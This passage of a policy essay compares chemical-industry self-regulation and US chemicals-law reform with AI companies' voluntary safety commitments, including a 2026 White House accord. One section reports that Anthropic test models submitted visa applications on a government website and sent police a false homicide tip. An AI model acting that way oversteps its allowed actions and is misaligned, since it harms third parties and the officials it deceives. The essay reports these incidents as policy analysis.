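The association eventually tightened the programme, and the research seems to have helped. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* mentions a federal report that credited King and Lenox's work with a direct role in the reform. When Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) covered Lenox's findings, an industry representative replied that a new management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification had replaced the old codes. From 2005, every member also needed independent third-party certification.

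Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found that certification had, on average, no statistically discernible effect on pollution. They studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, comparing members' emissions before and after certification was introduced with those of plants outside the programme. Like Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, they corrected for the fact that companies chose whether to join.

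The most likely explanation is that the certifiers had no numerical target to enforce. An auditor can confirm that a company has a system for reducing waste without checking how much waste it has reduced. Gallup found that most Americans want independent experts to test AI systems, but those experts can enforce only what the standard requires.

### Offering just enough to prevent a law

If the codes did so little for the environment, companies must have had another reason to adopt them. *Green firms bearing gifts* (*Regulation*, 2003) argues that cost savings and environmentally minded customers explain only a modest part of voluntary environmental action, and that such action is profitable because it gives companies a chance to influence regulation.

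Maxwell and colleagues turned this idea into a formal model, which they published in 2000. Their model has three stages:

1. Companies choose a level of voluntary pollution control, which may be zero, and cannot undo it later.
2. Citizens see what the companies have done and decide whether to campaign for a law. If they campaign, they pay to get informed and organised, and then they pay again to lobby. The companies lobby against them, and the contest settles how much extra control the law will require.
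3. Companies make and sell their products, at a higher cost if they have installed more pollution control.

The companies think ahead. They look for the lowest level of voluntary control, *Z*, at which citizens gain nothing by campaigning:

U(Z) = U(Z + L) − m − f

Here U is how well off citizens are at a given level of control, L is the extra control a campaign would win, m is what each citizen would spend on lobbying, and f is each citizen's share of the cost of organising. At this level of control citizens do not campaign, so the companies avoid both the stricter law and the expense of fighting it.

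When organising is very expensive for consumers, companies offer no voluntary controls, because nobody will campaign. As organising gets cheaper, companies have to offer more, up to the level at which voluntary control costs them as much as fighting a law and living with it. If organising gets cheaper still, they may stop offering voluntary controls altogether. So a government that subsidises consumer campaigners could, in theory, end up with less voluntary action.

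Companies also have to agree among themselves, because each would prefer to do nothing while its competitors placate the public. A trade association helps them agree, and Maxwell and colleagues think antitrust authorities should usually let companies coordinate on pollution control.

They conclude that citizens are better off with the voluntary offer than they would have been if the companies had offered nothing and the citizens had fought for a law. The companies' new equipment is already in place when citizens decide whether to campaign, so a campaign would start from a higher level of control. To prevent one, the companies have to offer something citizens prefer to campaigning from that level. The result holds as long as lobbying by one side does not much change how effective the other side's lobbying is.

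But being better off than after an expensive political fight is a low standard. In the same model, the fight leads to weaker control than would be best for society, partly because many citizens find it harder to share the cost of lobbying than a few companies do. The voluntary offer can be even weaker than the control that results from the fight.

The model also assumes that voluntary control is real and irreversible. That is reasonable for a new production process but not for Responsible Care, whose codes a company could adopt without changing much in its plants. Such an offer deters a campaign only if citizens overestimate it. The same doubt applies to AI labs' pledges to governments.

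### Two kinds of distrust

Maxwell and colleagues' model has no term for trust, but trust would fit into it in two places. Distrust of an industry makes campaigning easier, because angry people need less persuading to join. Distrust of the regulator makes a law less valuable, because people expect officials to enforce it badly.

Suppose a law would be worth 100 to citizens and a campaign to pass it would cost them 30. Citizens would gain 70 by campaigning, so the companies must offer voluntary controls worth 70 to stop them. For simplicity, this ignores the effect of the offer on a later campaign.

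| Illustrative case | Value of the law to citizens | Cost of campaigning | Companies' offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens trust the regulator and are not especially angry | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| They expect the regulator to enforce only half the law | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| They trust the regulator but are angry at the industry | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| They distrust the regulator and are angry at the industry | 50 | 10 | 40 |

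Anger at the industry raises the companies' offer from 70 to 90, while doubt about the regulator lowers it to 20. If citizens expected the regulator to enforce less than 30% of the law, they would not campaign, and the companies would not need to offer anything.

With both kinds of distrust the offer is 40, lower than when people felt neither. That result depends on the figures, and milder doubts about the regulator would reverse it. But even if anger made campaigning free, citizens who expected half the law would never get an offer above 50.

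Most Americans distrust both AI companies and the government that would regulate them, so the American public is in the last row. A poll showing public anger at AI companies does not mean the companies will feel more pressure if the same public thinks nothing Congress passes will work.

Campaigners can avoid this problem by asking for a law that depends less on the regulator, such as the Toxics Release Inventory. It required companies to publish figures, which are easier to verify than a factory's safety, and left investors and neighbours to draw their own conclusions.

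### The test across American states

Maxwell and colleagues also tested their main prediction, that companies cut pollution voluntarily when the threat of regulation is greater. They looked at releases of 17 toxic chemicals in each American state from 1987 to 1992. Releases fell by 40% in that time although, by their account, no regulation required it.

They measured the threat of law by the number of Sierra Club and Natural Resources Defense Council members per head, because a state with many members already has people who care about pollution and know how to organise. Pollution could also affect membership, so they used the membership predicted from such things as each state's level of education and its vote in the 1988 presidential election. States with higher predicted membership had lower releases per dollar of manufacturing, and the effect was highly significant. States that began with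 the dirtiest industry also improved most, and only Montana did not improve at all.

This is decent evidence, though not as strong as it looks. Well-educated states that vote Democratic may attract cleaner factories for reasons unrelated to campaigning. In that case, predicted membership would correlate with lower pollution even if no company feared a law.

In February 1991 the EPA asked companies to cut releases of the same 17 chemicals from their 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. It offered publicity and some technical help, and did not penalize companies that refused. Between 1991 and 1994, releases of these chemicals fell by 42%, compared with 22% for the others in the inventory. Maxwell and colleagues think companies may have read the request as a warning that regulation was coming.

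Economists still disagree about whether the request itself had any effect, because releases were already falling. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions*, found that regulators scrutinized participating companies less afterwards. So a company could also have volunteered to face less scrutiny, a motive that has little to do with public opinion.

All of this evidence concerns the threat from campaigners. None of these studies measured whether people trusted the EPA to enforce a law, so the second row of the table is an untested prediction.

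### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The American nuclear industry also regulated itself after a disaster, but it did so while an active government regulator oversaw it. In 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, and also to follow stricter government ones. That December the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

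The institute's inspections are much more demanding than a signed form. According to the oil spill commission, a team of about 20 people, many of them on loan from other power companies, inspects each site every two years. They spend two weeks there and several more on preparation and review. The institute grades every site from 1 to 5, and once a year its president reads the grades aloud to all the chief executives in a private room. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain why at the meeting. The industry's insurer also sees the grades and charges well-run plants less.

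Like the nuclear institute, Responsible Care relied on executives' fear of embarrassment, but the institute was also backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator. From late 1984 the institute's inspectors reported problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including staff sleeping on the job, and the company's answers did not satisfy them. The regulator then ordered the plant to shut. When the company submitted a plan for reopening, a panel from the institute condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs. After that, other companies took the institute seriously.

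Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard history of the institute, considers it a surprising success. The title refers to the risk that an accident at any plant could ruin all the companies. The oil spill commission credits the institute with helping to reduce emergency shutdowns and cut the industry's rate of radiation accidents to a sixth of its level in the 1980s. Federal inspectors and insurers were also working in this period, so the institute was not responsible for all of the improvement. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has complained that some inspections were not sceptical enough and that the industry pays for them.

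King and Lenox caution that nuclear power also differs from chemicals in that it had far fewer companies and regulation limited competition between them, so a company that spent money on safety was less likely to lose customers to one that did not. Even so, King later concluded that effective programmes of this kind generally need the threat of government regulation, or pressure from campaign groups, to discipline their members.

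Public trust probably mattered less here than the power companies' belief that the regulator would close a bad plant, which is why they obeyed the institute. The institute keeps its grades secret, so it could not have reassured many people, and the public's reaction to Three Mile Island kept the industry from expanding for over three decades. A regulator can therefore support strong self-regulation without being popular, provided the companies expect it to act.

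### Signing without much to carry out

Chemical companies reached level two on the scale of acceptance by signing the Responsible Care pledge, because the public distrusted them and they wanted to avoid regulation. It is less clear that they reached level three. Members seem to have prevented some accidents, but they did not cut pollution faster than non-members, even after certification began.

The backlash hypothesis explains why the chemical industry created Responsible Care. It also partly explains the fall in emissions, since the right-to-know law followed Bhopal and companies cut emissions most where campaigners were strongest. But the companies that joined the programme did not improve fastest, so a large number of voluntary pledges is poor evidence that backlash has improved companies' conduct.

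The capture hypothesis explains the content of the programme better. The industry wrote the codes, left out targets and assessed its own compliance. According to a study of the association's confidential documents, cited by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. This is not capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because there was no regulator to capture. Even as a publicity effort, the programme could still have prevented accidents.

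The nuclear comparison gives some support to the legitimacy hypothesis, but only to its claim about competence. Power companies accepted oversight from a regulator they expected to act, whatever the public thought of it. If the chemical companies' publicity effort was meant to keep Congress from toughening the general law on chemicals, they got what they wanted for three decades after Bhopal, when Congress left the core of that law unchanged.

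## Reform of the US chemicals law

Congress left the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 alone for those three decades. The act gave the EPA power to regulate industrial and commercial chemicals, apart from products such as pesticides, medicines and food, which have their own laws. The law was weak and cost chemical companies little, but in 2009 their trade association asked Congress to strengthen it.

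### Sixty-two thousand chemicals already on sale

When the EPA began reviewing chemicals in 1979, about 62,000 were already on the market, and the Act let them stay there unless the agency could make a case against them. *Chemical Regulation* (Stephenson, 2009), testimony from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, explains why it rarely could. Before the EPA could order tests on an existing chemical, it had to find that the available data were inadequate and that testing was necessary. It also had to find that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and people or the environment were heavily exposed. The agency often needed the test results to justify requiring the tests. Each testing rule took two to ten years, and in three decades the EPA required tests for only about 200 chemicals.

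A company with a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days before making it, but did not have to test it first. About 85% of these notices contained no health or safety data. About 95% contained something the company claimed as confidential, so outsiders could not easily check them.

Even good evidence of harm was not enough for a ban. Asbestos causes lung cancer, and in 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA issued a rule to phase out almost all asbestos products. The agency estimated that the rule would save 148 to 202 lives over 13 years and cost $450 million to $800 million. Companies sued, and a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban.

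In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit accepted that asbestos was toxic. But the Act required the EPA to use the "least burdensome" rule that gave adequate protection, and a total ban was the most burdensome option. The EPA therefore had to show that each milder option, such as warning labels or stricter workplace limits, would not be enough. It had compared only a world with no new rules and a world with no asbestos. The judges also objected that the EPA had not considered whether the substitutes caused cancer, and that banning asbestos pipe would cost $43 million to $76 million for each life saved.

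The point about substitutes was fair, since replacing one carcinogen with another may not save any lives. The figure for pipe is less convincing because asbestos diseases usually take decades to appear, and a 13-year count misses many of the lives a ban would save. The judges noticed the short period but treated it as another fault in the EPA's case.

According to Rothschild (2024), the EPA stopped trying to ban chemicals under the Act after the ruling, and people came to see the law as having no practical force. From 1976 to 2009, the agency restricted only five existing chemicals, including the aerosol propellants that American companies gave up quickly.

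### How doubts about the EPA reached the companies

The Act overrode state rules only for chemicals on which the EPA had acted. The EPA had acted on so few that states could regulate nearly all the others, and some did. *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (Yen and Bowers, 2021) describes these state laws as a response to worries about chemicals and to the lack of federal action. The EPA's weakness therefore left companies facing up to fifty state regulators.

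In February 2011 Cal Dooley, president of the American Chemistry Council, told a Senate subcommittee that a "fundamental lack of confidence in our nation's chemicals management system" had led to misinformation, lawsuits, and state and local bans (Dooley 2011, *It's Time to Modernize TSCA*). He said it had also led shoppers and retailers to drop products he considered safe. The council, formerly the Chemical Manufacturers Association, had run the American version of Responsible Care. Dooley was describing how public opinion affects company decisions through the market, and his industry was losing sales as a result.

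Dooley offered no polls to support this account, and he had an obvious reason to present state laws as a result of misplaced fear. He also told the senators that companies would not make products they did not already believe were safe. So he seems to have cared more about the public believing the EPA's approvals than about the agency finding new dangers.

Meanwhile, the EU had adopted REACH (Registration, Evaluation and Authorization of Chemicals) in 2006, which made the American law look even weaker. REACH took effect in June 2007 and was phased in over 11 years. It requires companies to supply information on the health and environmental effects of any chemical they sell above a certain volume. For substances of very high concern, a company needs authorization for each use. To get it, the company must show that it can adequately control the risks, or that the benefits outweigh them and no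 suitable alternative exists.

REACH also made it cheaper for American companies to accept a stronger EPA. Those that sold in Europe would have to produce safety data anyway, and the council wanted the EPA to use data from REACH before asking for new tests. REACH made a stricter American law seem likely too. *Industry Safety Initiative Deserves Applause*, an article in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, called such a law inevitable and praised the council for not waiting for it.

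### What the industry asked for

On 4 August 2009 the council published ten principles for a new law. Executives from Dow, Albemarle and the much smaller Shepherd Chemical joined Dooley at the launch, according to EPOnline's *American Chemistry Council Calls for TSCA Overhaul* (2009). The council went surprisingly far in some of them, asking that the EPA be able to require tests without first proving a risk, and that it have a range of controls that included bans. The agency would consider costs when choosing a control, but not when deciding whether a chemical was safe.

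None of the ten principles mentioned overriding state law. The subject came up within two months, when the council, in a statement in Powder & Bulk Solids (2009), warned of a patchwork of state and federal laws and promised reforms that would "promote public confidence". By 2011 Dooley was telling senators that regulating chemicals was "not a job for state or local governments" and that they lacked the expertise.

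The council was less keen on actual bills. When Senator Frank Lautenberg introduced one in April 2010, the council called it a first step and said that the 1976 Act had protected public health. A later version passed a Senate committee in July 2012. In *The new Safe Chemicals Act fulfills every detail*, a post for the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), Denison (2012) compared that version with the council's ten principles and found that it closely matched all of them, which was not apparent from the council's comments. Denison supported the bill, however, and a bill can match a principle on paper without matching the council's view of how strict the safety test should be. The principles also left out protection from state bans, which the council plainly wanted, so a bill could satisfy all ten without providing it.

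The council's support for openness had limits too. One of its principles called for better public access to safety information while protecting trade secrets. According to Earthjustice (2012), an environmental law group, the council argued in January 2012 against an EPA policy on disclosing health and safety studies.

### What each side got in 2016

President Obama signed the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act on 22 June 2016. It amended the 1976 law, and much of it followed the council's principles:

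| | 1976 Act | Council's principles, 2009 | 2016 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chemicals | Company notifies the EPA and may usually go ahead | No specific request | EPA must make a safety finding before sale |
| Costs | Part of deciding whether a risk is unreasonable | Considered only when choosing controls | Considered only when choosing controls |
| Timing | No deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals | Set timeframes | Enforceable deadlines |
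| Money | Fees go to the Treasury | Enough staff and resources | Fees help pay for the EPA's work, up to $25 million a year |
| State law | Overridden for a few chemicals | Not mentioned | Overridden for each chemical the EPA deals with |

The new law also dropped the "least burdensome" test that had defeated the asbestos ban. The largest change the industry had not asked for was the requirement for a safety finding on new chemicals. In 2011 Dooley had said that the law's existing process for approving new chemicals worked well.

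In return, the companies got partial preemption of state law, which works one chemical at a time. Once the EPA has settled which uses of a chemical its evaluation will cover, states cannot pass new restrictions on those uses. This block ends when the EPA publishes its evaluation or misses its deadline, at most three and a half years after the evaluation starts, according to Bloomberg Law's *TSCA Preemption*. If the EPA then finds no unreasonable risk, or issues its own rule, states cannot restrict those uses without a waiver. State restrictions from before 22 April 2016 remain in force, as do measures that states take under older laws, such as California's Proposition 65, which requires warnings about chemicals that cause cancer.

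States can still regulate any chemical that the EPA has not taken up. EDF judged that the Senate's 2015 bill preempted state regulation more than the old law did, but much less than a 2013 bill would have. Toxic-Free Future, a campaign group, complains in its factsheet *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety* (2026) that the Act took too much power from the states, but says they can still take the lead on many chemicals, if not most.

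Preemption gave companies a reason to want the EPA to work quickly, because states can regulate again if the agency misses a deadline. But a finding of no unreasonable risk blocks state regulation just as well as a ban does, so preemption gave companies no reason to want the agency to be strict. Bloomberg Law's *Delays in EPA's Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* (2026) reported that the EPA missed a deadline in 2026, which opened the way for states to regulate more than a dozen chemicals.

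### Did the industry's acceptance last?

The industry went to court over the EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers. In 2020 the agency examined 53 uses one by one and found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 (Bergeson, Engler and colleagues, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). In 2022, under a new president, the agency replaced these findings with a single finding that the chemical as a whole was too risky, and it stopped taking workers' protective equipment into account. Its 2024 rule banned 40 uses and set strict limits for the other 13. The rule limited workers' average exposure over eight hours to 2 parts per million, compared with 25 under the existing workplace standard (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*).

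The American Chemistry Council joined two small companies in challenging the rule. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, also sued because it wanted a stricter one. On 15 September 2026 the court that had overturned the asbestos ban cancelled this rule. It held that the EPA had to judge each use separately and lacked evidence for assuming that workers went without protection. The 2016 reform had kept the requirement that the EPA support its rules with "substantial evidence", a stricter test than courts apply to most agencies' rules.

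The lawsuit does not show that the council went back on its word, because its 2009 principles asked the EPA to consider each chemical's various uses, which is the point it won on. The victory also has a drawback, since the Act blocks state restrictions only where the EPA has issued a rule or a finding of no unreasonable risk. Methylene chloride now has neither, apart from an older EPA rule on certain consumer uses, so states can presumably restrict many of the uses that the EPA tried to ban in 2024.

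The industry's campaign over new chemicals is harder to reconcile with its earlier requests. The EPA must now decide whether a new chemical is "not likely to present" an unreasonable risk or "may present" one. On behalf of an industry coalition, Engler (2026) argued in *Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler* that it is unclear where the line between the two falls and how certain the agency has to be. A cautious reviewer could put almost any new chemical in the "may" category. The American Chemistry Council, which wants Congress to change the law, says reviews also routinely miss their legal deadlines.

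Those problems are real, but the proposed remedies went well beyond them. In January 2026 a House subcommittee considered a draft that would have changed most of the Act's main provisions, including those on testing and existing chemicals (JD Supra, *House Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Legislation to Modernize TSCA*). A narrower Senate draft that March dealt with new chemicals and fees. More than 30 scientists, health professionals and campaigners urged the Senate not to weaken the law (SEJ, *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk*, 2026). Doa (2025) had already asked Congress not to reopen a "hard-fought bipartisan compromise", and counted the safety finding among its main gains.

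The fees gave the industry's allies in Congress some leverage. The EPA's power to collect them was due to expire in June 2026, and the Senate draft combined renewal of that power with the changes to reviews. By mid-November Congress had not renewed it. The Democrats had just won control of both chambers for the following year. In *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, Aidala (2026) thought the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but would probably not make larger changes to the law.

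An underfunded agency reviews chemicals slowly, so an industry that complains about delay ought to want the fees renewed without conditions. But the companies did have a grievance about consistency. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on TSCA Hearing* argued that frequent changes of approach had reduced confidence in the process. For example, the EPA reversed its position on methylene chloride, so a company's plans based on the 2020 findings would have been out of date two years later.

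### A stronger regulator, or relief from the states?

Chemical companies may have asked for a stronger EPA because the public didn't trust a weak one, or because they wanted to escape stricter state laws. They would have made the same speeches about public confidence in either case, so their actions are better evidence of their motives than what they said publicly.

The ten principles support the view that companies wanted a more credible regulator. They offered the EPA real powers before the council had publicly asked for anything on state law, and most of those powers ended up in the Act. The dispute over new chemicals is evidence against that view. A council concerned mainly with public confidence should have valued a rule that the EPA must find a chemical safe before anyone sells it, but the industry has spent much of its effort since 2016 trying to loosen how the EPA applies that rule.

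Both motives probably came from the same distrust. States passed their own laws because the EPA was not acting, and according to Dooley, retailers dropped products because customers had no faith in the system. Chemical companies had been content with a weak EPA for more than thirty years, and they asked for a stronger one only when its weakness began to cost them money. They might never have asked if the 1976 Act had blocked state laws completely.

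Preempting state laws, whether on chemicals or AI, is risky for the public because it removes some of the pressure that led the industry to negotiate. The 2016 Act reduced this risk by letting states regulate again whenever the EPA is late.

The industry reached level four, supporting binding law, but only partly reached level five. It helped overturn the methylene chloride rule in court, which was lawful but still resistance. The backlash hypothesis explains why companies wanted a new law, although the pressure came from decades of federal inaction rather than one alarming event. Capture explains some of the law's terms, but the safety finding and the deadlines make it weak capture at most. The legitimacy hypothesis does worst when applied to the public's trust, since companies asked to strengthen a regulator that people doubted. It does better when applied to the companies' own trust, which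 the EPA's reversals damaged.

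## AI companies' voluntary commitments to governments

The leading AI companies began by making promises, as the chemical industry had in 1989. They signed one set at the White House in July 2023, another at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, and a third at the White House in September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed all three. No law enforced either industry's promises, but the AI companies made theirs to governments, while the chemical companies had made theirs to their own trade association.

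### What the companies promised in 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to President Biden's White House in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

The July version of the White House commitments applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which left out everything then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. For the September signatories, many of which did not compete at the frontier, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best.

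Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what all 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They used the wording of the eight commitments to break them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outside experts attack its models to find dangerous behaviour (external red-teaming). Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, giving a 1 if the company's own published documents showed that it had done what it promised and a 0 otherwise. They ignored leaks and press reports.

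The average score was 52%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for the eight promises varied widely:

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Test models for dangers, using staff and outside experts | 35% |
| Share information on risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
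| Protect unreleased model weights from theft | 17% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Watermark or otherwise label AI-made sound and images | 92% |
| Publish what models can do, their limits and their proper uses | 64% |
| Research risks to society, and protect privacy and children | 55% |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges and teach people about it | 35% |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting their weights. One of the study's tables gives Palantir, a data-analysis company, full marks, which would raise the average to 23%, but the text lists Palantir among the 11.

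### What a zero means

A company scores zero for anything it does but doesn't publish. Only the promise on public reporting committed companies to publishing anything, so a company could have kept most of its promises and still scored badly. Security is the clearest example, since a company has good reason not to describe how it guards its model weights. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably disclose something without helping thieves.

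Other features of the scoring also raise the companies' results. Fourteen of them got full marks for watermarking, but only eight made sound or images, so most of the others had nothing to label. Without the four watermarking indicators, the average would be about 47%. The researchers also gave companies credit for good steps even when their other conduct contradicted those steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

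The score also depends on what companies chose to write about themselves, and some of their claims did not show that they had kept their commitments. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers wanted evidence that it had shared more than was already public. Salesforce cited its programme for rewarding people who find security flaws but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

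So the 52% could understate or overstate what the companies did. It is a better measure of how much the public could know about it. Six of the first seven signatories had also sent *MIT Technology Review* brief accounts of their progress after a year. The magazine found some evidence of testing, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence that the companies shared information or let outsiders report problems.

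### How much of this was oversight?

Oversight requires somebody outside the company to examine it, and few of the 30 indicators test for that. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government. Both had signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, direct access to their models. Half of the 16 companies had used outside testers, and five had published the results of safety evaluations. All 16 had published what their models could do, which also helps promote the models.

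It is also unclear how much the pledges changed the companies' behavior. The researchers did not score the companies before they signed, or any company that never signed. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69% and the September group averaged 45%, even though both groups had at least 15 months to act on their pledges. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's normal business was closer to what the White House asked for.

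The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that works on safety standards. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in the same month as the pledges, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The members' record looks much better than that of Responsible Care, but King and Lenox could follow both members and non-members of that programme over several years. A similar study of AI companies might find that the Forum helped its members, or only that large developers joined it.

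### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Nine of them had already made voluntary commitments to the White House. The other seven were xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and six companies from outside the United States: G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral from France, and Zhipu from China.

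There were again eight commitments, aimed at better risk management, more accountability for how companies develop and release AI, and enough transparency for outsiders. Their core was a safety framework, a document setting out how a company will manage the risks of its most capable models. The Frontier Model Forum has published guidance partly to help its members meet these commitments.

A company that writes its own framework also decides how strict it will be. Responsible Care's pollution code worked in much the same way. A lab that broke its Seoul commitment by falling short of a strict framework could still be safer than a competitor that fully complied with a weak one.

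Zhipu and Mistral work under very different governments, yet both signed the same text as the American labs. Public trust in any one country's regulators therefore can't have had much influence on the terms, though it might have affected how companies behaved at home afterwards.

Signing more commitments does not necessarily mean accepting more oversight. The White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the G7 code of conduct overlap, and all three call for internal and external testing. Anthropic keeps a web page that matches each of its commitments with what it has done, and the same safety test can count towards several commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that other companies publish something similar, although they note that the page shows only Anthropic's own view of its record.

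### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed commitments in both 2023 and 2024, did not sign.

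The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls" and to hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls worked. Each would also set up a board committee to evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the controls should monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and prevent them from hacking other systems, and the staff in charge should have enough power to do this. Duball also reports that nobody announced any means of enforcement. The signatories added that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

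The auditor is the main advance on 2023, when the White House created no way to check whether companies kept their promises. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and the reports go to the company's own board, so a lab could do badly in an audit without the public finding out. The nuclear industry's institute also keeps its grades secret, but it had the backing of a federal regulator that could close a plant.

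Much of the accord also asked for little that was new. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before. The companies also helped write it. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the leaders had drafted a list of principles. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

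Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that the companies would police each other, because "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong. The nuclear institute is based on the same idea, as its members feared that one accident could ruin them all. The idea is less convincing for AI labs, which compete much harder. A lab that discovers a rival's safety problem might rather take the rival's customers than help it recover.

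### "Not optional"

Trump appointed the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to oversee relations with the labs. Carter (2026) reported the appointment on 4 October in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Five days later the task force issued its first demand.

The White House's AI reporting mandate followed a disclosure by Anthropic. One of the company's test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August, but the department had not processed any of them. Another Anthropic model had sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and reported them to the government in the second week of October. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi,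 Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the task force's full response.

The task force told Anthropic to be open with the public and the organisations affected, and to help anyone harmed. It then told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any damage. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders wrote, calling it "a critical national security obligation". They did not say what would happen to a company that did not disclose an incident.

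Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes the order as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the labs. The source of the duty to report is also unclear. The task force's leaders referred to the "memorandum of understanding" that Trump had secured from the labs and told companies to honour their obligations, as though the accord had created such a duty. But the steps the companies had agreed to concerned controls, auditors and boards. The government seems to have used a voluntary promise as the basis for a demand that went beyond it.

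Companies have little reason to obey a demand like this if they expect to be able to hide their incidents. Anthropic came forward and received a public reprimand, while a company that said nothing would have avoided one and risked no stated penalty. The task force may have noticed the problem, because it later urged federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. That would encourage reporting, but it might also let companies escape the consequences of serious mistakes. Similarly, Innes and Sam found that chemical companies that volunteered to cut pollution faced less scrutiny afterwards.

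Anthropic's disclosure is some evidence of good conduct, since the company reported the incidents before anyone told it that it had to. The disclosure reflects less well on the company's controls, because Anthropic took more than four months to discover the visa application from May.

### Deadlines but no results

On 15 October the task force held its first official meeting and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force set up a working group on the accord and planned a system for labs to warn the government of breaches and other problems. It also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. It did not discuss new laws or rules.

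The accord had no dates in it until 3 December, when the task force and the six companies agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor, set up its own safety-monitoring team, and announce a dated plan for technical safety controls |
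| End of January 2027 | Settle its own minimum standards for the controls, and try to have independent directors meet to check whether it is complying |

In early December, more than two months after signing, the companies were still promising to appoint their auditors. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies will also set the "minimum internal standards" themselves, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who are supposed to check them. If those standards are vague, the auditors will have as little to enforce as Responsible Care's certifiers did.

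The dates are still an improvement, since journalists and legislators can now see whether a company has missed one. The board meeting is the exception, because a company only has to "aim" to hold it, so missing the date would hardly break the commitment.

### Trust and the threat of law in the three rounds

The three rounds took place under quite different threats of law, while public distrust hardly changed:

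| | July 2023 | May 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7, later 16 | 16 | 6 |
| Threat of law | The White House promised "decisive action"; a binding order on test reports followed within months | The European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act that year | The president opposed new rules and Congress was at an impasse, though states were passing laws |
| Americans who doubted the government's ability to regulate AI | About 63% (Fox News) | 62% (Pew, 2024) | 67% (Pew, February) |
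| Outside check on compliance | None | None | Auditors whom the companies hire |

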